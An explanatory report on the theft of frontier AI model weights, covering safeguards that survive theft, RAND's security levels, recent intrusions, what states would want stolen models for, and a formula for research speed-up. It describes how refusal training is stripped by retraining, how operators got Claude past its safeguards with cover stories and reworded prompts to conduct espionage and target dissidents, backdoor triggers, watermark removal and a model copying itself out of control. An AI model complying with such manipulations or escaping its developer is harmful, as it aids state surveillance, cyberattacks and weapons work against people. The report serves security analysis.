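# Theft-robust safeguards and what states want from stolen AI model weights

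## What is the argument, and which safeguards survive a theft?

Theft-robust safeguards are protections meant to keep working after a thief has copied an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) model. Some are built into the model, such as training that makes it decline harmful requests and is hard to remove. Others exist in society at large, such as vaccines, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and software with fewer exploitable flaws. A few governments have intelligence services that hardly any company could keep out. Some people concerned with AI safety expect those services to steal the best models whatever the developers do, so they argue for investing in safeguards that limit the harm that follows.

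One objection to this conclusion is that it addresses the wrong danger. A state that stole a frontier model (one at or near the limit of current capability) would have its own uses for it, such as speeding up AI research, improving its intelligence gathering and strengthening its armed forces. Neither a vaccine stockpile nor training that stops a model from explaining how to culture a virus would prevent those uses. If the objection is right, the only protection against such a state is secrecy, or a lead large enough that the stolen copy soon falls out of date.

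### What a thief gets, and what the developer loses

Model weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model turns an input into an output. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes of storage, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organisation RAND (2024) that supplied much of the vocabulary for this subject. The weights contain the result of nearly all the expensive work of building a model. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (units of text a little shorter than a word). At half a cent, the $78 million spent training GPT-4 would have bought about 15 trillion tokens of output. A thief also needs chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which is the structure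 that the weights fit into. RAND considered the architecture harder to protect than the weights, and thought a thief might be able to infer it from them.

Whoever has the weights and enough chips can run the model without limit, copy it and train it further. Attackers may also be able to search a model they hold for weaknesses they can exploit in similar models that a company still keeps on its own servers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence to which over 100 experts contributed (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

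Much of the protection around a commercial model runs on the developer's servers and is not part of the weights. Customers send their requests to those servers, often through an application programming interface (API), so the developer can ban accounts, review requests, limit their number and run separate filters over prompts and answers. A thief who runs a private copy sends nothing to the developer's servers, so none of these protections apply to it. The developer also cannot fix faults in the stolen copy, because the thief can ignore updates.

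The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) described the same loss of monitoring for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. It also observed that large models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects how well legal takedown requests work. A state with its own data centres would have little reason to comply with such a request. Bengio and colleagues judged that stolen weights would carry risks similar to those of open-weight models, potentially without any of the mitigations, because a thief faces none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressure that a company does.

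Companies can revoke stolen keys to an AI model, but this safeguard doesn't work once the weights themselves are stolen. In 2026, criminals stole many of the keys companies use to pay for AI models. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reported on one thief who supplied such keys to a resale service called Jet Night and made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, costing the victim nearly $1 million. But the service also suffered several outages, probably because victims had noticed the break-ins and revoked the keys.

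### What may remain

Three kinds of safeguard are copied along with a stolen model because developers build them into its weights. One is refusal training, which adjusts the weights so that the model declines harmful requests. A thief can reverse it with more training. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) names LoRA, a way of retraining a model with little compute, as one technique that can remove such guardrails and leave the model's general performance intact.

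A developer can instead keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering it from the training data, so that the model never learns, for example, the details of handling a pathogen. A thief who trains the model further then has no hidden ability to unlock and must teach it the missing subject from scratch. According to Bengio and colleagues, filtering can hold up ten times better against hostile retraining than defences added afterwards, though it may also weaken some useful abilities.

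Tamper-resistant safeguards come from training methods that try to make retraining a model to remove them fail or become expensive. The standard for judging whether safeguards would withstand a state's engineers is disputed. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* argues that the leak of a dangerous model does no disastrous harm only if the safety technique is virtually certain never to be defeated, even by attacks invented later. This is reasonable because a thief keeps the file and can wait for better tools, but it is too strict a test of whether a safeguard is worth having. A safeguard that delayed the thief by a year would fail the test, though a year may matter a great deal in a field that moves this fast.

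Societal defences survive a theft because they never depended on the developer. A company that screens orders for synthetic DNA can catch a dangerous sequence whether the customer had help from a licensed model, a stolen one or none. Bengio and colleagues give other examples of what they call societal resilience, including procedures for responding to AI-assisted cyberattacks. They also caution that there is little concrete evidence on how well most such measures work in an AI context, so a defence that survives a theft may still be ineffective.

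### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

Arguments about theft easily become confused when one person is thinking of a criminal gang and another of a national intelligence agency. RAND tried to give both people a common scale in its report. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of reaching the weights, in nine categories. Many are familiar, such as stolen passwords and unpatched software. Others are espionage methods, such as bribery, extortion, placing an agent among the job applicants and reading signals that leak from hardware. The list also includes armed break-in and military takeover. Eight of the 38 are probably feasible only for state-grade attackers, so a company that defends itself against ordinary criminals may never have considered them.

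RAND then defined five Security Levels, each by the attackers it should thwart, and attached a benchmark of protective measures to each.

| Level | Attackers the level should thwart | Independent security layers in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | None specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort | None specified |
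| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, insiders, industrial spies, well-resourced terrorist organisations | Two |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Four |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Eight |

For the attacker at the top of this scale, RAND had in mind an operation comparable to as many as 1,000 specialists working for years on a single target, with a budget of up to $1 billion and decades of state infrastructure behind them. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable.

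In the table, terrorist organisations appear at SL3 and top-tier states (the few with the most capable intelligence services and cyber forces) at SL5. A developer that reached SL3 or SL4 but could go no further would therefore mostly keep terrorists out, and the thieves who still got in would be states. If the argument for theft-robust safeguards is that top-tier states will steal the model anyway, the safeguards need to be judged against those states, or against anyone to whom they might pass the model.

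RAND explicitly excluded planning for the aftermath of a theft and protecting anything other than weights from its scope. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) has since filled part of the second gap by extending the framework to the research know-how behind a model, with 44 attack vectors and five parallel levels. Such know-how is harder to protect than a file of several terabytes because a spy can sometimes get it from a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

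### The record of thefts

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND, however, counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. It cited press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024, neither of which was stolen by a state.

Intrusions multiplied in 2026, but by the end of November none had led to a confirmed theft of a frontier developer's weights. In October a security start-up called Cathedral got into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours through the software the company uses for sales and personnel. It reached salaries, meeting transcripts and internal messages about the most advanced models. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) reports Anthropic's assurance that nobody reached the code or the weights.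 In July, three researchers from Hacktron AI had reached OpenAI's internal code repository in under 72 hours, after spending less than $3,000 on AI tools. Neither group had a state behind it, which makes the ease of entry more worrying, although the weights are better protected than the systems these groups entered.

The closest case to a weight theft occurred at Fireworks AI, which runs infrastructure that other companies use to deploy their models. According to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), which relayed a Bloomberg report, an investigation of a breach in early October established that the attackers had accessed partially created models in some cases. In its own bulletin on that breach, the company said it had found no evidence of access to models, training data or queries, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta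 a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). The two accounts may come from different stages of the inquiry. Even the more serious account does not describe a foreign government obtaining a finished frontier model.

Distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, is much better documented. In September 2026, three US agencies accused six China-based companies of using it on an industrial scale to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). RAND lists distillation as an attack vector, but distillation copies some of a model's ability without taking its weights.

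The lack of any known case of a state stealing model weights offers little comfort. Several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of never became public, and such intruders usually remain in a system for years before anyone discovers them. Anthropic took the risk seriously enough to halt the pre-training of a top-class base model for more than a month to strengthen its protection against theft of weights and intellectual property. It disclosed this in its share-offering documents, and the Bulgarian outlet Таралеж relayed Reuters' report on them in *Anthropic повече от месец е спряла обучението на нов модел*. With no known case to examine, claims about what a state would do with stolen weights have to rest on its interests and its conduct with other technologies.

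### Preparing for the aftermath, and the case against it

Some of RAND's interviewees shared the belief that top-tier states will succeed. They held that no system could ever significantly hinder those states' highest-priority operations, although other interviewees thought the SL3 measures would suffice against everybody.

An online exchange about plans for safe AI development shows how this belief can lead people to prefer theft-robust safeguards. One participant argued that a model able to make AI research ten times faster calls for SL5, meaning that a top-priority Chinese operation to steal it would have an 80 to 90 per cent chance of failing over two years. Another, who had worked in formal security, replied that nobody could promise this for a file in constant use. Companies would refuse the necessary isolation and controls on suppliers. If they accepted them, the burden would more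 or less shut them down, and a rival with laxer security would take the lead. When pressed for an alternative, this participant leaned towards reducing the risks that follow a theft, but admitted to having no good answer. Companies would be reluctant to prepare for a theft because they would first have to admit that their own defences will probably fail.

Nevo, the lead researcher on RAND's 2024 report, draws the opposite lesson from the same threat. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, he proposes a national sprint to reach the top security level.

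The case against relying on theft-robust safeguards has no standard text. Its parts, listed in order below, are scattered across different sources, and the third is more often assumed than argued.

1. States that steal frontier models mainly have strategic aims: faster AI research, military and intelligence capability, economic strength, internal control. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how well the US government could detect and respond to AI threats, includes a scenario in which a state steals weights out of a desire for superpower status. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) likewise treats such a theft as a loss of national competitiveness, one that could wipe out years of technological advantage and make racing between rivals worse. This premise would fail if the states capable of the theft intended to cause mass deaths with the model. It would be seriously weakened if stolen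 copies tended to escape from states to people who did.

2. Developers and governments build theft-robust safeguards against terrorist-style misuse, meaning mass harm by an individual or small group, above all with biological or chemical weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to their 2025 models after tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons. Those safeguards were not all of the theft-robust kind, but they show which danger developers had in view. A safeguard that survives theft and takes aim at a state's own purposes would be a counterexample. Hardened software is the obvious candidate, because state hackers and criminals can exploit the same flaws.

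3. Such safeguards do little against strategic aims. This does not follow from the first two premises, since a tool made for one purpose may serve another, and it needs evidence of its own. It would be false if, for example, the safeguards in the weights cost a well-funded state many months of work or a large part of the model's usefulness. It would also be false if better-defended networks took away much of what a state could gain by attacking with the model.

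4. So only secrecy or a maintained lead protects against a state thief. The word "only" goes beyond the first three steps, because it assumes that no other kind of protection works. Limits on the thief's supply of chips would refute it if they kept the stolen model from being of much use. Locks that tie a model to particular hardware would do the same, and so would threats of retaliation that made the theft not worth attempting.

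Even if all four steps hold, they do not settle where the next dollar should go. If no company can keep out a top-tier state and no lead lasts long, secrecy and a lead would be the right protections but unobtainable. Money spent on vaccines and software repair might then still do more good than money spent on security that fails. The participant in the exchange who preferred to prepare for the aftermath could therefore accept every premise and keep that preference. Overturning it requires the further claim that better security or a longer lead is achievable at a tolerable price.

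## What would a state want a stolen frontier model for?

No government has published its reasons for wanting a stolen frontier model. The evidence consists of arguments by people who study the question, and of records of what states do with models they can already access. States can buy or steal accounts, download weights that a developer has published, or train their own models on the outputs of US models. Claims about what they would do with stolen weights are inferences from that conduct, and most of the evidence concerns China.

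### What a stolen copy adds to an account

A state agency can often use a US model without stealing it. Anthropic does not sell access to its model Claude in China, but its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes cases of Chinese police and state security offices using Claude, as well as Iranian security bodies and Russian spies. The report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A state that steals the weights must therefore want something that an account does not offer.

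One reason a state would want stolen weights is secrecy, because anyone who sends a request to Claude shows it to an American company. When a local Chinese state security bureau asked Claude for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, Anthropic's investigators could see which event it was watching. Military users have more to hide. In 2025, researchers in Unit 96941 of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, wrote that third-party models were unsuitable for classified information, according to a Reuters investigation carried by NDTV, *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI*. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code and then trained a Chinese model on the summaries, so that the finished tool ran entirely inside military networks. With stolen weights, they could have run GPT-3.5 itself on those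 networks.

A private copy also frees its holder from refusals and bans, but so far this has been a limited advantage because account holders get round both fairly easily. In one case, Claude refused to write a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the Chinese party-state's term for suppressing unrest and dissent. The operator tried different prompts and obtained guidance that named ten private citizens as targets. In another case, Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that relayed Claude to life-science researchers in countries Anthropic does not serve, but the operator was back within days.

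A state gets the same freedom from any capable model it runs on its own machines. A consultant working with Mali's intelligence service used Claude to design a surveillance platform, but the platform runs on a local model. Anthropic's ban ended the design work, but the platform kept running. Stealing a model is worth the trouble only if it can do something that the state's own models, or free ones, cannot.

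Lohn (2026), who leads a team working on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, estimated that Chinese models tend to be about half a year behind the US leaders. He gave the estimate in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, his April testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. By his estimate, a theft would save China roughly six months, which would matter much more for some uses than for others.

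### Cyber operations

Lohn told the commission that China's motives for stealing AI had been limited until recently, but that they were growing because the leading models had begun to give a tactical advantage, especially in cybersecurity. A system from the company XBow had topped a 2025 leaderboard for bug bounties (payments for reporting software flaws), finding more flaws than any human, and Anthropic's new Mythos model had attracted a lot of attention from specialists.

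In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected the best-documented state operation run with a frontier model. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

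Its operators chose the targets and built a framework that split each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own, such as scanning a network or testing a password. Instances of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, carried out the tasks. To get past Claude's training, the operators claimed to work for security firms testing clients' defences. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and exploring the network behind it, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

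With its own copy of the weights, the group would not have needed a cover story. It could also have continued for longer, because Anthropic noticed the sustained activity, mapped it over ten days, banned the accounts and notified victims. A private copy would still sometimes have reported passwords that did not work and discoveries that were already public, as Claude did.

Lohn saw nothing sophisticated in the attacks. Anthropic called the operation highly sophisticated, but agreed that the group relied overwhelmingly on freely available hacking tools. The model helped by trying many approaches without tiring. Defenders rely on many imperfect barriers that together are supposed to stop an attacker, and Lohn argued that this strategy fails against an AI that keeps probing for gaps. Even so, as of April 2026, he considered a substantial boost to China's intrusion ability more hypothetical than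 realised.

Some of the cases Anthropic has since published make this less hypothetical. One Russian group used Claude to check whether security products detected its malware and to rebuild the malware until they no longer did. It targeted more than 20 organisations, many connected with Ukraine or military drones, and stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. Another group, which worked from Changsha, China, and included two undergraduates, had Claude search around the clock for unknown flaws in security products. One of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Anthropic calls this operation espionage but does not attribute it to a state body.

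Both groups used Anthropic's ordinary models. The company found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable ones, Fable and Mythos, which have extra safeguards. A state hacking unit therefore has a good reason to steal those models. A few months' lead is valuable in hacking because a software flaw is most useful before anyone else has found it.

### Withheld models and undisclosed flaws

Withholding a model because it is dangerous gives foreign governments another reason to steal it. When Lohn testified, Anthropic was giving some organisations advance access to Mythos for defensive work, but other outsiders could not try it. Lohn said China would have to steal the model to find out what it could do.

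The Cipher Brief opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* treats unreleased models as the main risk to US interests. It predicts that those companies use internally will be especially good at software engineering and scientific research. It also warns that Chinese hackers could end up knowing more about advanced US models than American national security leaders do.

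However, a state doesn't need a model's weights to learn what the model can do. A few days of access through an insider or a customer's stolen credentials might be enough. According to Anthropic, one Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but failed by every route. The company's one case of misuse involving a Fable- or Mythos-class model was illicit distillation, which suggests that outsiders can sometimes reach the most capable models without breaking in.

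Lohn also named as a target AI companies' backlog of thousands of software flaws that their models have discovered. Anthropic had not released its full list because the volume had overwhelmed the company, and some maintainers of the affected software had stopped paying for reports because they could not keep up. A thief with such a list could start attacking at once, without needing chips to run a model.

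The list of flaws would lose value as maintainers repaired them, but repairs take time. Operators cannot easily restart some systems, and a patch occasionally crashes the computers it is meant to protect. Attackers can also study a published patch to find the flaw it fixes, then attack anyone who has not installed the patch. A company could therefore guard its weights perfectly and still lose the list, which is what a hacking unit could use soonest.

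### Military planning and weapons

The closest known case to an army holding stolen US weights is ChatBIT, a Chinese tool built on weights that Meta published. Pomfret and Pang report in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* that six researchers from three institutions, two of them under the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, adapted an early Llama model to gather and process intelligence. The researchers hoped to extend it to strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions. Meta's terms forbid military use, but the company has few ways to enforce them once anyone can download the weights.

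A thief would have the same freedom with a much better model. It is unclear how much the researchers achieved with theirs, since Reuters could not confirm ChatBIT's capabilities and the researchers did not say whether it had entered service. A Meta vice-president doubted that 100,000 military dialogue records, a tiny amount by the field's standards, could have added much.

The Reuters investigation of July 2026 provides broader evidence, covering more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation, analysed over 60 of the papers. Reuters checked the literature and added about two dozen military-linked cases. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) gives a separate account based on openly available papers from 2024 to 2026. Neither account describes its search method or what it left out.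 The collection is good evidence that the practice exists in many institutions, but it doesn't reliably show how common the practice is.

The papers are mainly about distillation, but they are useful here because they show what the researchers wanted the resulting models for.

| Institution | Model they learned from | Intended use | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLA Unit 96941 | GPT-3.5 | Summarising software code on military networks | Trained and tested, with summaries about as good as GPT-3.5's |
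| Academy of Military Sciences | No US model named | Recognising targets on tactical hardware | Ran in simulated operations with drones, ships and unmanned submarines |
| National University of Defense Technology | No US model named | Letting drones analyse live video without communications | Model made smaller for use on drones |
| North University of China | Claude 3 Haiku | Social media monitoring and content moderation | Classifier built, use proposed |
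| China Electronics Technology Group | No US model named | Recognising faces through street cameras in low light | Model made smaller for camera processors |
| PLA Army Engineering University | None | Small tools that break other models' safeguards | Proposed in a survey paper |

Several of these are working models, but neither account establishes that any of them is a finished system in regular service. The target-recognition model came closest, but it ran in a simulation. Cheung writes more broadly that distilled models are already in use or proposed for use in surveillance, military and cyber operations. One of the examples is a set of tools for collecting intelligence and tracing cyberattacks, but the paper cited for it is a survey of the field, which is weak evidence that anyone built them. But such work is usually published one to two years after it is done, so Cheung regards the papers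 as showing the least that China can now do.

The drone and target-recognition cases show demand for small military models, but not specifically for American ones. Chinese forces can use domestic models. *Reuters*, The Decoder's summary of an earlier investigation, reports that several PLA procurement documents mention the Chinese model DeepSeek. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-based system could analyse 10,000 combat scenarios in 48 seconds, which would take a traditional planning team 48 hours. The state arms maker Norinco has presented a DeepSeek-powered combat support vehicle, according to HotNews.ro's *Câini roboți și roiuri de drone cu inteligență artificială*. Reuters could not establish whether all the products in that investigation existed, and a patent does not prove that anyone uses the technology.

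A frontier model is far too large to run on a drone, so an army would use a stolen one partly to train smaller models. The Cipher Brief expects Chinese developers to take an unreleased model and transfer its abilities to smaller, cheaper ones. With the weights, they could collect as many of the model's answers as that training required.

Weapons engineers would gain from a model that doesn't refuse their requests and that its developer can't monitor. Internazionale reports in *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) that Anthropic found operators in China, Russia and Yemen using Claude to develop weapons software or to support procurement and intelligence for weapons programmes. Anthropic's wider list of such misuse includes work on missiles, armed drones, bombs, and the systems that aim and control them. The company also found scientists in state-supported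 programmes using Claude for research on dangerous viruses and toxins, but does not claim that they intended harm.

### Intelligence analysis, surveillance and censorship

States' use of AI for surveillance is better documented than their use of it in weapons. One Chinese office used Claude to compile dossiers on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists, Falun Gong members and Taiwanese Christians. Each dossier had a section on leverage that officials might exploit. Anthropic reports that this single office was producing thousands of investigations a month, work that had once required many teams of analysts. Another operator, who knew no Arabic, tried to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters by having Claude draft messages in Syrian dialect and translate the replies.

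Censorship and propaganda work followed the same pattern. A Chinese contractor ran an automated system that took in 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day, scored them for political sensitivity, and rewrote critical reporting in official terminology for government briefings.

Most of this surveillance work is translation, summary and formatting, which depend more on volume and discretion than on having the best model. Mali's platform, for example, was designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. The consultant used a frontier model to write the software, but a local model was good enough for the daily work of compiling dossiers. A state with decent models of its own would probably gain little in surveillance by stealing a better one.

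Sifting through stolen secrets may be an exception. GTG-1002 had Claude search a technology company's databases and sort the results by intelligence value. A spy service would rather not do that work on American servers.

The cases are also a skewed sample, because Anthropic chose the ones it considered most notable and sees only the use of its own models. An agency with strict secrecy rules would keep its most sensitive work away from a foreign company, so the cases probably underrepresent the work for which a private copy would matter most.

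### AI research, industrial catch-up and resale

Banerjee doubts several of the possible motives in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post he calls hastily written. He thinks weights alone would teach rival researchers little about building the next model, because they reveal little beyond the architecture. But if the company trained the model on its internal documents, a thief might extract trade secrets by asking the model for them.

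Banerjee sees more value in using the stolen model as a researcher. His example is a future OpenAI model, available only inside the company, that makes AI research five times faster. A country that was behind could steal it and speed up its own research. He suspects that an unreleased model without that effect may be less worth stealing. Lohn's testimony gives a reason to disagree, because a model that excels at finding software flaws is useful to a hacking unit even if it doesn't speed up research.

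Money is a weaker motive. Banerjee argues that a state would not profit by selling public access to a stolen model. Russia, for example, lacks the chips and economies of scale to match OpenAI's prices, and if the stolen model was unreleased, he assumes that the victim would release its best model and undercut the thief. Public sale would also expose the theft, because a developer can train a model to respond in a particular way to a secret passphrase, then try the passphrase on any suspicious service. He thinks a state is unlikely to publish stolen weights for the same reason, and because doing so would damage its diplomatic relations. He can imagine activists publishing them out of conviction, and he also lists the case of a model copying itself out of its developer's control.

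He thinks a state could resell the weights to another government, perhaps for $100 million or more, but he is unsure they would be worth that much. Open-weight models may be only a couple of months behind the frontier, and he assumes that only countries racing to build advanced AI would buy.

A Chinese company could reduce the risk of exposure by distilling a stolen model in private and selling only the resulting smaller model. The Cipher Brief expects such copies to offer comparable abilities at much lower prices and to erode US companies' market position. Cheung also describes work by PLA-affiliated researchers on removing watermarks, the hidden signs that might let a developer recognise its model's output in a copy. But Chinese companies already distil US models through ordinary requests. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation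 Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes this as the core of their development strategy, probably with their government's knowledge. A state that wants its industry to catch up therefore has less reason to steal a model, because this method already works and carries less risk.

### Is China in the same race?

Banerjee's research motive is strongest for a country that is trying to reach the most advanced AI first. Lohn warned the commission against assuming that China is such a country. In his account, US companies race to build the most capable systems at any cost, hoping for AI that can replace much of the workforce and improve itself. China instead tries to get its models widely used, by offering free ones that are good enough for many purposes and cheap to develop. These undercut US services and reduce the leverage the United States would have as the world's supplier. Even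 large American companies use the Chinese models, because they can run them on their own servers without sending sensitive data to OpenAI, Anthropic or Alphabet. A government with this goal might steal AI to help its own industry and weaken the American one, and care less about having the best model.

China's treatment of US technology partly supports this view. Its internet controls block the same AI services that US companies refuse to sell there. In late 2025 Washington loosened its export controls on AI chips, but the US commerce secretary told the Senate in April 2026 that China had not yet bought any of the newly permitted chips.

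Lohn suggested that China's leaders may fear depending on a supplier who could cut them off in a crisis, or using models that carry their makers' worldview or hidden triggers. Researchers have shown that 250 documents are enough to plant such a trigger. A leak of Anthropic's code also revealed a routine for poisoning models that try to copy its product. Nobody could cut off a stolen copy, but an army that relied on it would still have to consider what the developer might have hidden in it.

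Lohn called China's incentives for theft mixed, since the country also recruits AI experts abroad and Chinese companies have smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of chips.

Later events have made his contrast between the two races less clear. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model called Kimi K3 and claimed that it matched leading Western models. In comments to his investors that leaked the same month, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could give him only 16,000, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. At least some Chinese companies may settle for cheaper models because they lack the chips to train better ones. Stolen weights would be worth more to such a company than Lohn's account implies, because they would give it a model it lacks the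 chips to train.

If Lohn is nevertheless right about the Chinese government's priorities, China has less motive to use a stolen model to start runaway AI progress than some people fear. The motive to use one for cyber operations does not depend on those priorities, and neither does most military use.

### Russia, Iran and North Korea

Russia has less use for an AI research assistant because AI research needs chips for experiments, which Banerjee points out Russia lacks. Running a stolen model for a few hundred spies or weapons engineers would take far less hardware than serving the public. The Russian group that rebuilt its malware with Claude's help is the kind of user that would benefit. It also took control of hotel guest wifi through at least three wifi providers to infect visitors' devices. It was particularly interested in Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers.

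In Anthropic's records, Iran's security bodies concentrate on opponents of the regime at home and abroad. One organisation claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. It used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and pick out 39 opposition accounts. Claude refused its explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but the safeguards let through many requests for surveillance software. A private copy would remove the remaining refusals, though a freely available model might serve these purposes nearly as well.

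North Korean hackers have used Google's Gemini to plan attacks on cybersecurity companies and to study job specifications, according to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*. North Koreans have also infiltrated companies' IT departments under false identities. Such infiltration does not require a frontier model, and RAND lists it as one way to get a developer's weights. A state with these skills might be better at stealing a model than at using it.

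That makes resale more plausible for a state with few chips than for China. Banerjee's doubts concern the cash price, but a government could instead trade a copy for chips, weapons or diplomatic support. There is no public evidence of such a deal. If one took place, the state using the model might not be the one that stole it.

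## How much would theft add to a state's own AI progress?

A state that steals a model to speed up its own AI research gains only the difference between what it can do with the stolen model and what it could do with its own models. For models sold today, that difference is probably worth a few months of progress to China. It could be worth years if a developer built a much better research model, kept it inside the company, and lost it to a thief with enough chips to run many copies of it.

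### What the weights contain and what they leave out

Stolen weights give a state research labour it can use immediately. The state can run as many copies of the model as its chips allow and have them write code, run experiments and analyse results for its next model. Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, made this point about plans to have human-level AI systems do safety research. A thief could use the same systems to make AI more capable.

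Apart from the architecture, the weights reveal little about how the developer made the model. The thief does not get the training data, the training methods, or what the staff learned from failed experiments. According to RAND's report on protecting such know-how, better methods halved the computing power that language models needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. A state that stole a year of such progress could in principle train an equally good model with about a third of the chips. If it stole only the weights, it would have the finished model but would still have to discover or steal the methods to train a successor.

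*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027* (2025), a fictional scenario meant as a forecast, forecasts the theft of insights separately from the theft of weights. For insights, Dean asked whether a spy could steal one of the ten most important kilobytes from the past month. The weights came to about two terabytes. Dean says stealing the insights needs around a million times less bandwidth, though by his own figures it is two billion times less. He also estimated that about 1,000 employees had fairly broad access to the insights and could probably reproduce them from memory. The insights are therefore an easier target than the weights for a state that mainly wants to train better models, and the weights would mostly add labour.

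The essay *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), from the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests that weights do little for a holder's own progress. It says that people today can use an open-weight model but cannot improve on it, although some once feared that anyone with such a model could become their own frontier laboratory. This is true of most people who download one, because they lack the chips and staff to improve on it. A state with a national AI industry has both, even if it has fewer chips than it wants. Once a model can do AI research, using it can also help its holder improve on it.

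### A formula for the research speed-up

How much a model speeds up research depends on what share of the work it can do and how quickly it does it. Amdahl's law combines the two in a simple formula. Engineers use it to calculate how much faster a whole program runs when one part of it speeds up.

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/m)

Here *a* is the share of research work that AI can do, and *m* is how many times faster than people it does that share. Suppose a project would take people one year. With AI, the work that only people can do still takes 1 − *a* years, and the rest takes *a*/*m* years instead of *a*. The speed-up is one year divided by the sum of these two times.

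Nobody has measured *a* and *m* for any state, so the inputs below are only illustrations.

| Situation | *a* | *m* | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does half the work, ten times faster | 0.5 | 10 | about 1.8 |
| AI does nine-tenths of the work, ten times faster | 0.9 | 10 | about 5.3 |
| AI could do nine-tenths, but scarce chips limit it to twice human speed | 0.9 | 2 | about 1.8 |

When AI does half the work, even an infinitely fast AI could only double the overall speed, because the human half would still take as long as before. The limit rises to tenfold when AI does nine-tenths of the work. But a shortage of chips can cancel the whole advantage of the better model, as the last line of the table shows, and China's chip shortage would reduce that advantage.

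The gain from theft is the difference between these results and what the state could do alone. Suppose its own model already makes research 1.5 times faster, and the state needs seven months to build a model as good as the stolen one. In that time, its own model would give it 10.5 months' worth of unaided research. A stolen model with a speed-up of 1.8 would give it nearly 13 months' worth, a gain of about two months. With a speed-up of 5.3, it would get almost 37 months' worth, a gain of more than two years. Both estimates are a little too high, because the state's own models would improve in the meantime and its engineers would need time to get the stolen one working.

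The formula also leaves out several things that could matter more than the choice of inputs. It holds the research plan fixed, but if AI made ideas much easier to test, researchers would test many more of them, and the true gain could be larger than the formula's estimate. It also omits competition for chips. A copy of the model writing code uses chips that could have been running the experiment the code is for. By one estimate, experiments took 90 per cent of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and final training runs took 10 per cent.

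The formula also describes only a single moment. A better model may help produce an even better one, which raises *a* and *m* again. But researchers tend to make the easier discoveries first, so each further improvement may take more work than the last. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on which effect is stronger.

### What the measurements of 2026 suggest

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimated how close AI research is to what they call self-sustaining acceleration. In that state, AI's own contribution would keep speeding up progress even if companies added no staff or chips. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

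- how strongly training methods improve when research effort grows
- how strongly research effort grows when AI becomes more capable
- how strongly AI capability grows when methods improve

If the product is greater than one, each round of improvement brings a proportionally larger one.

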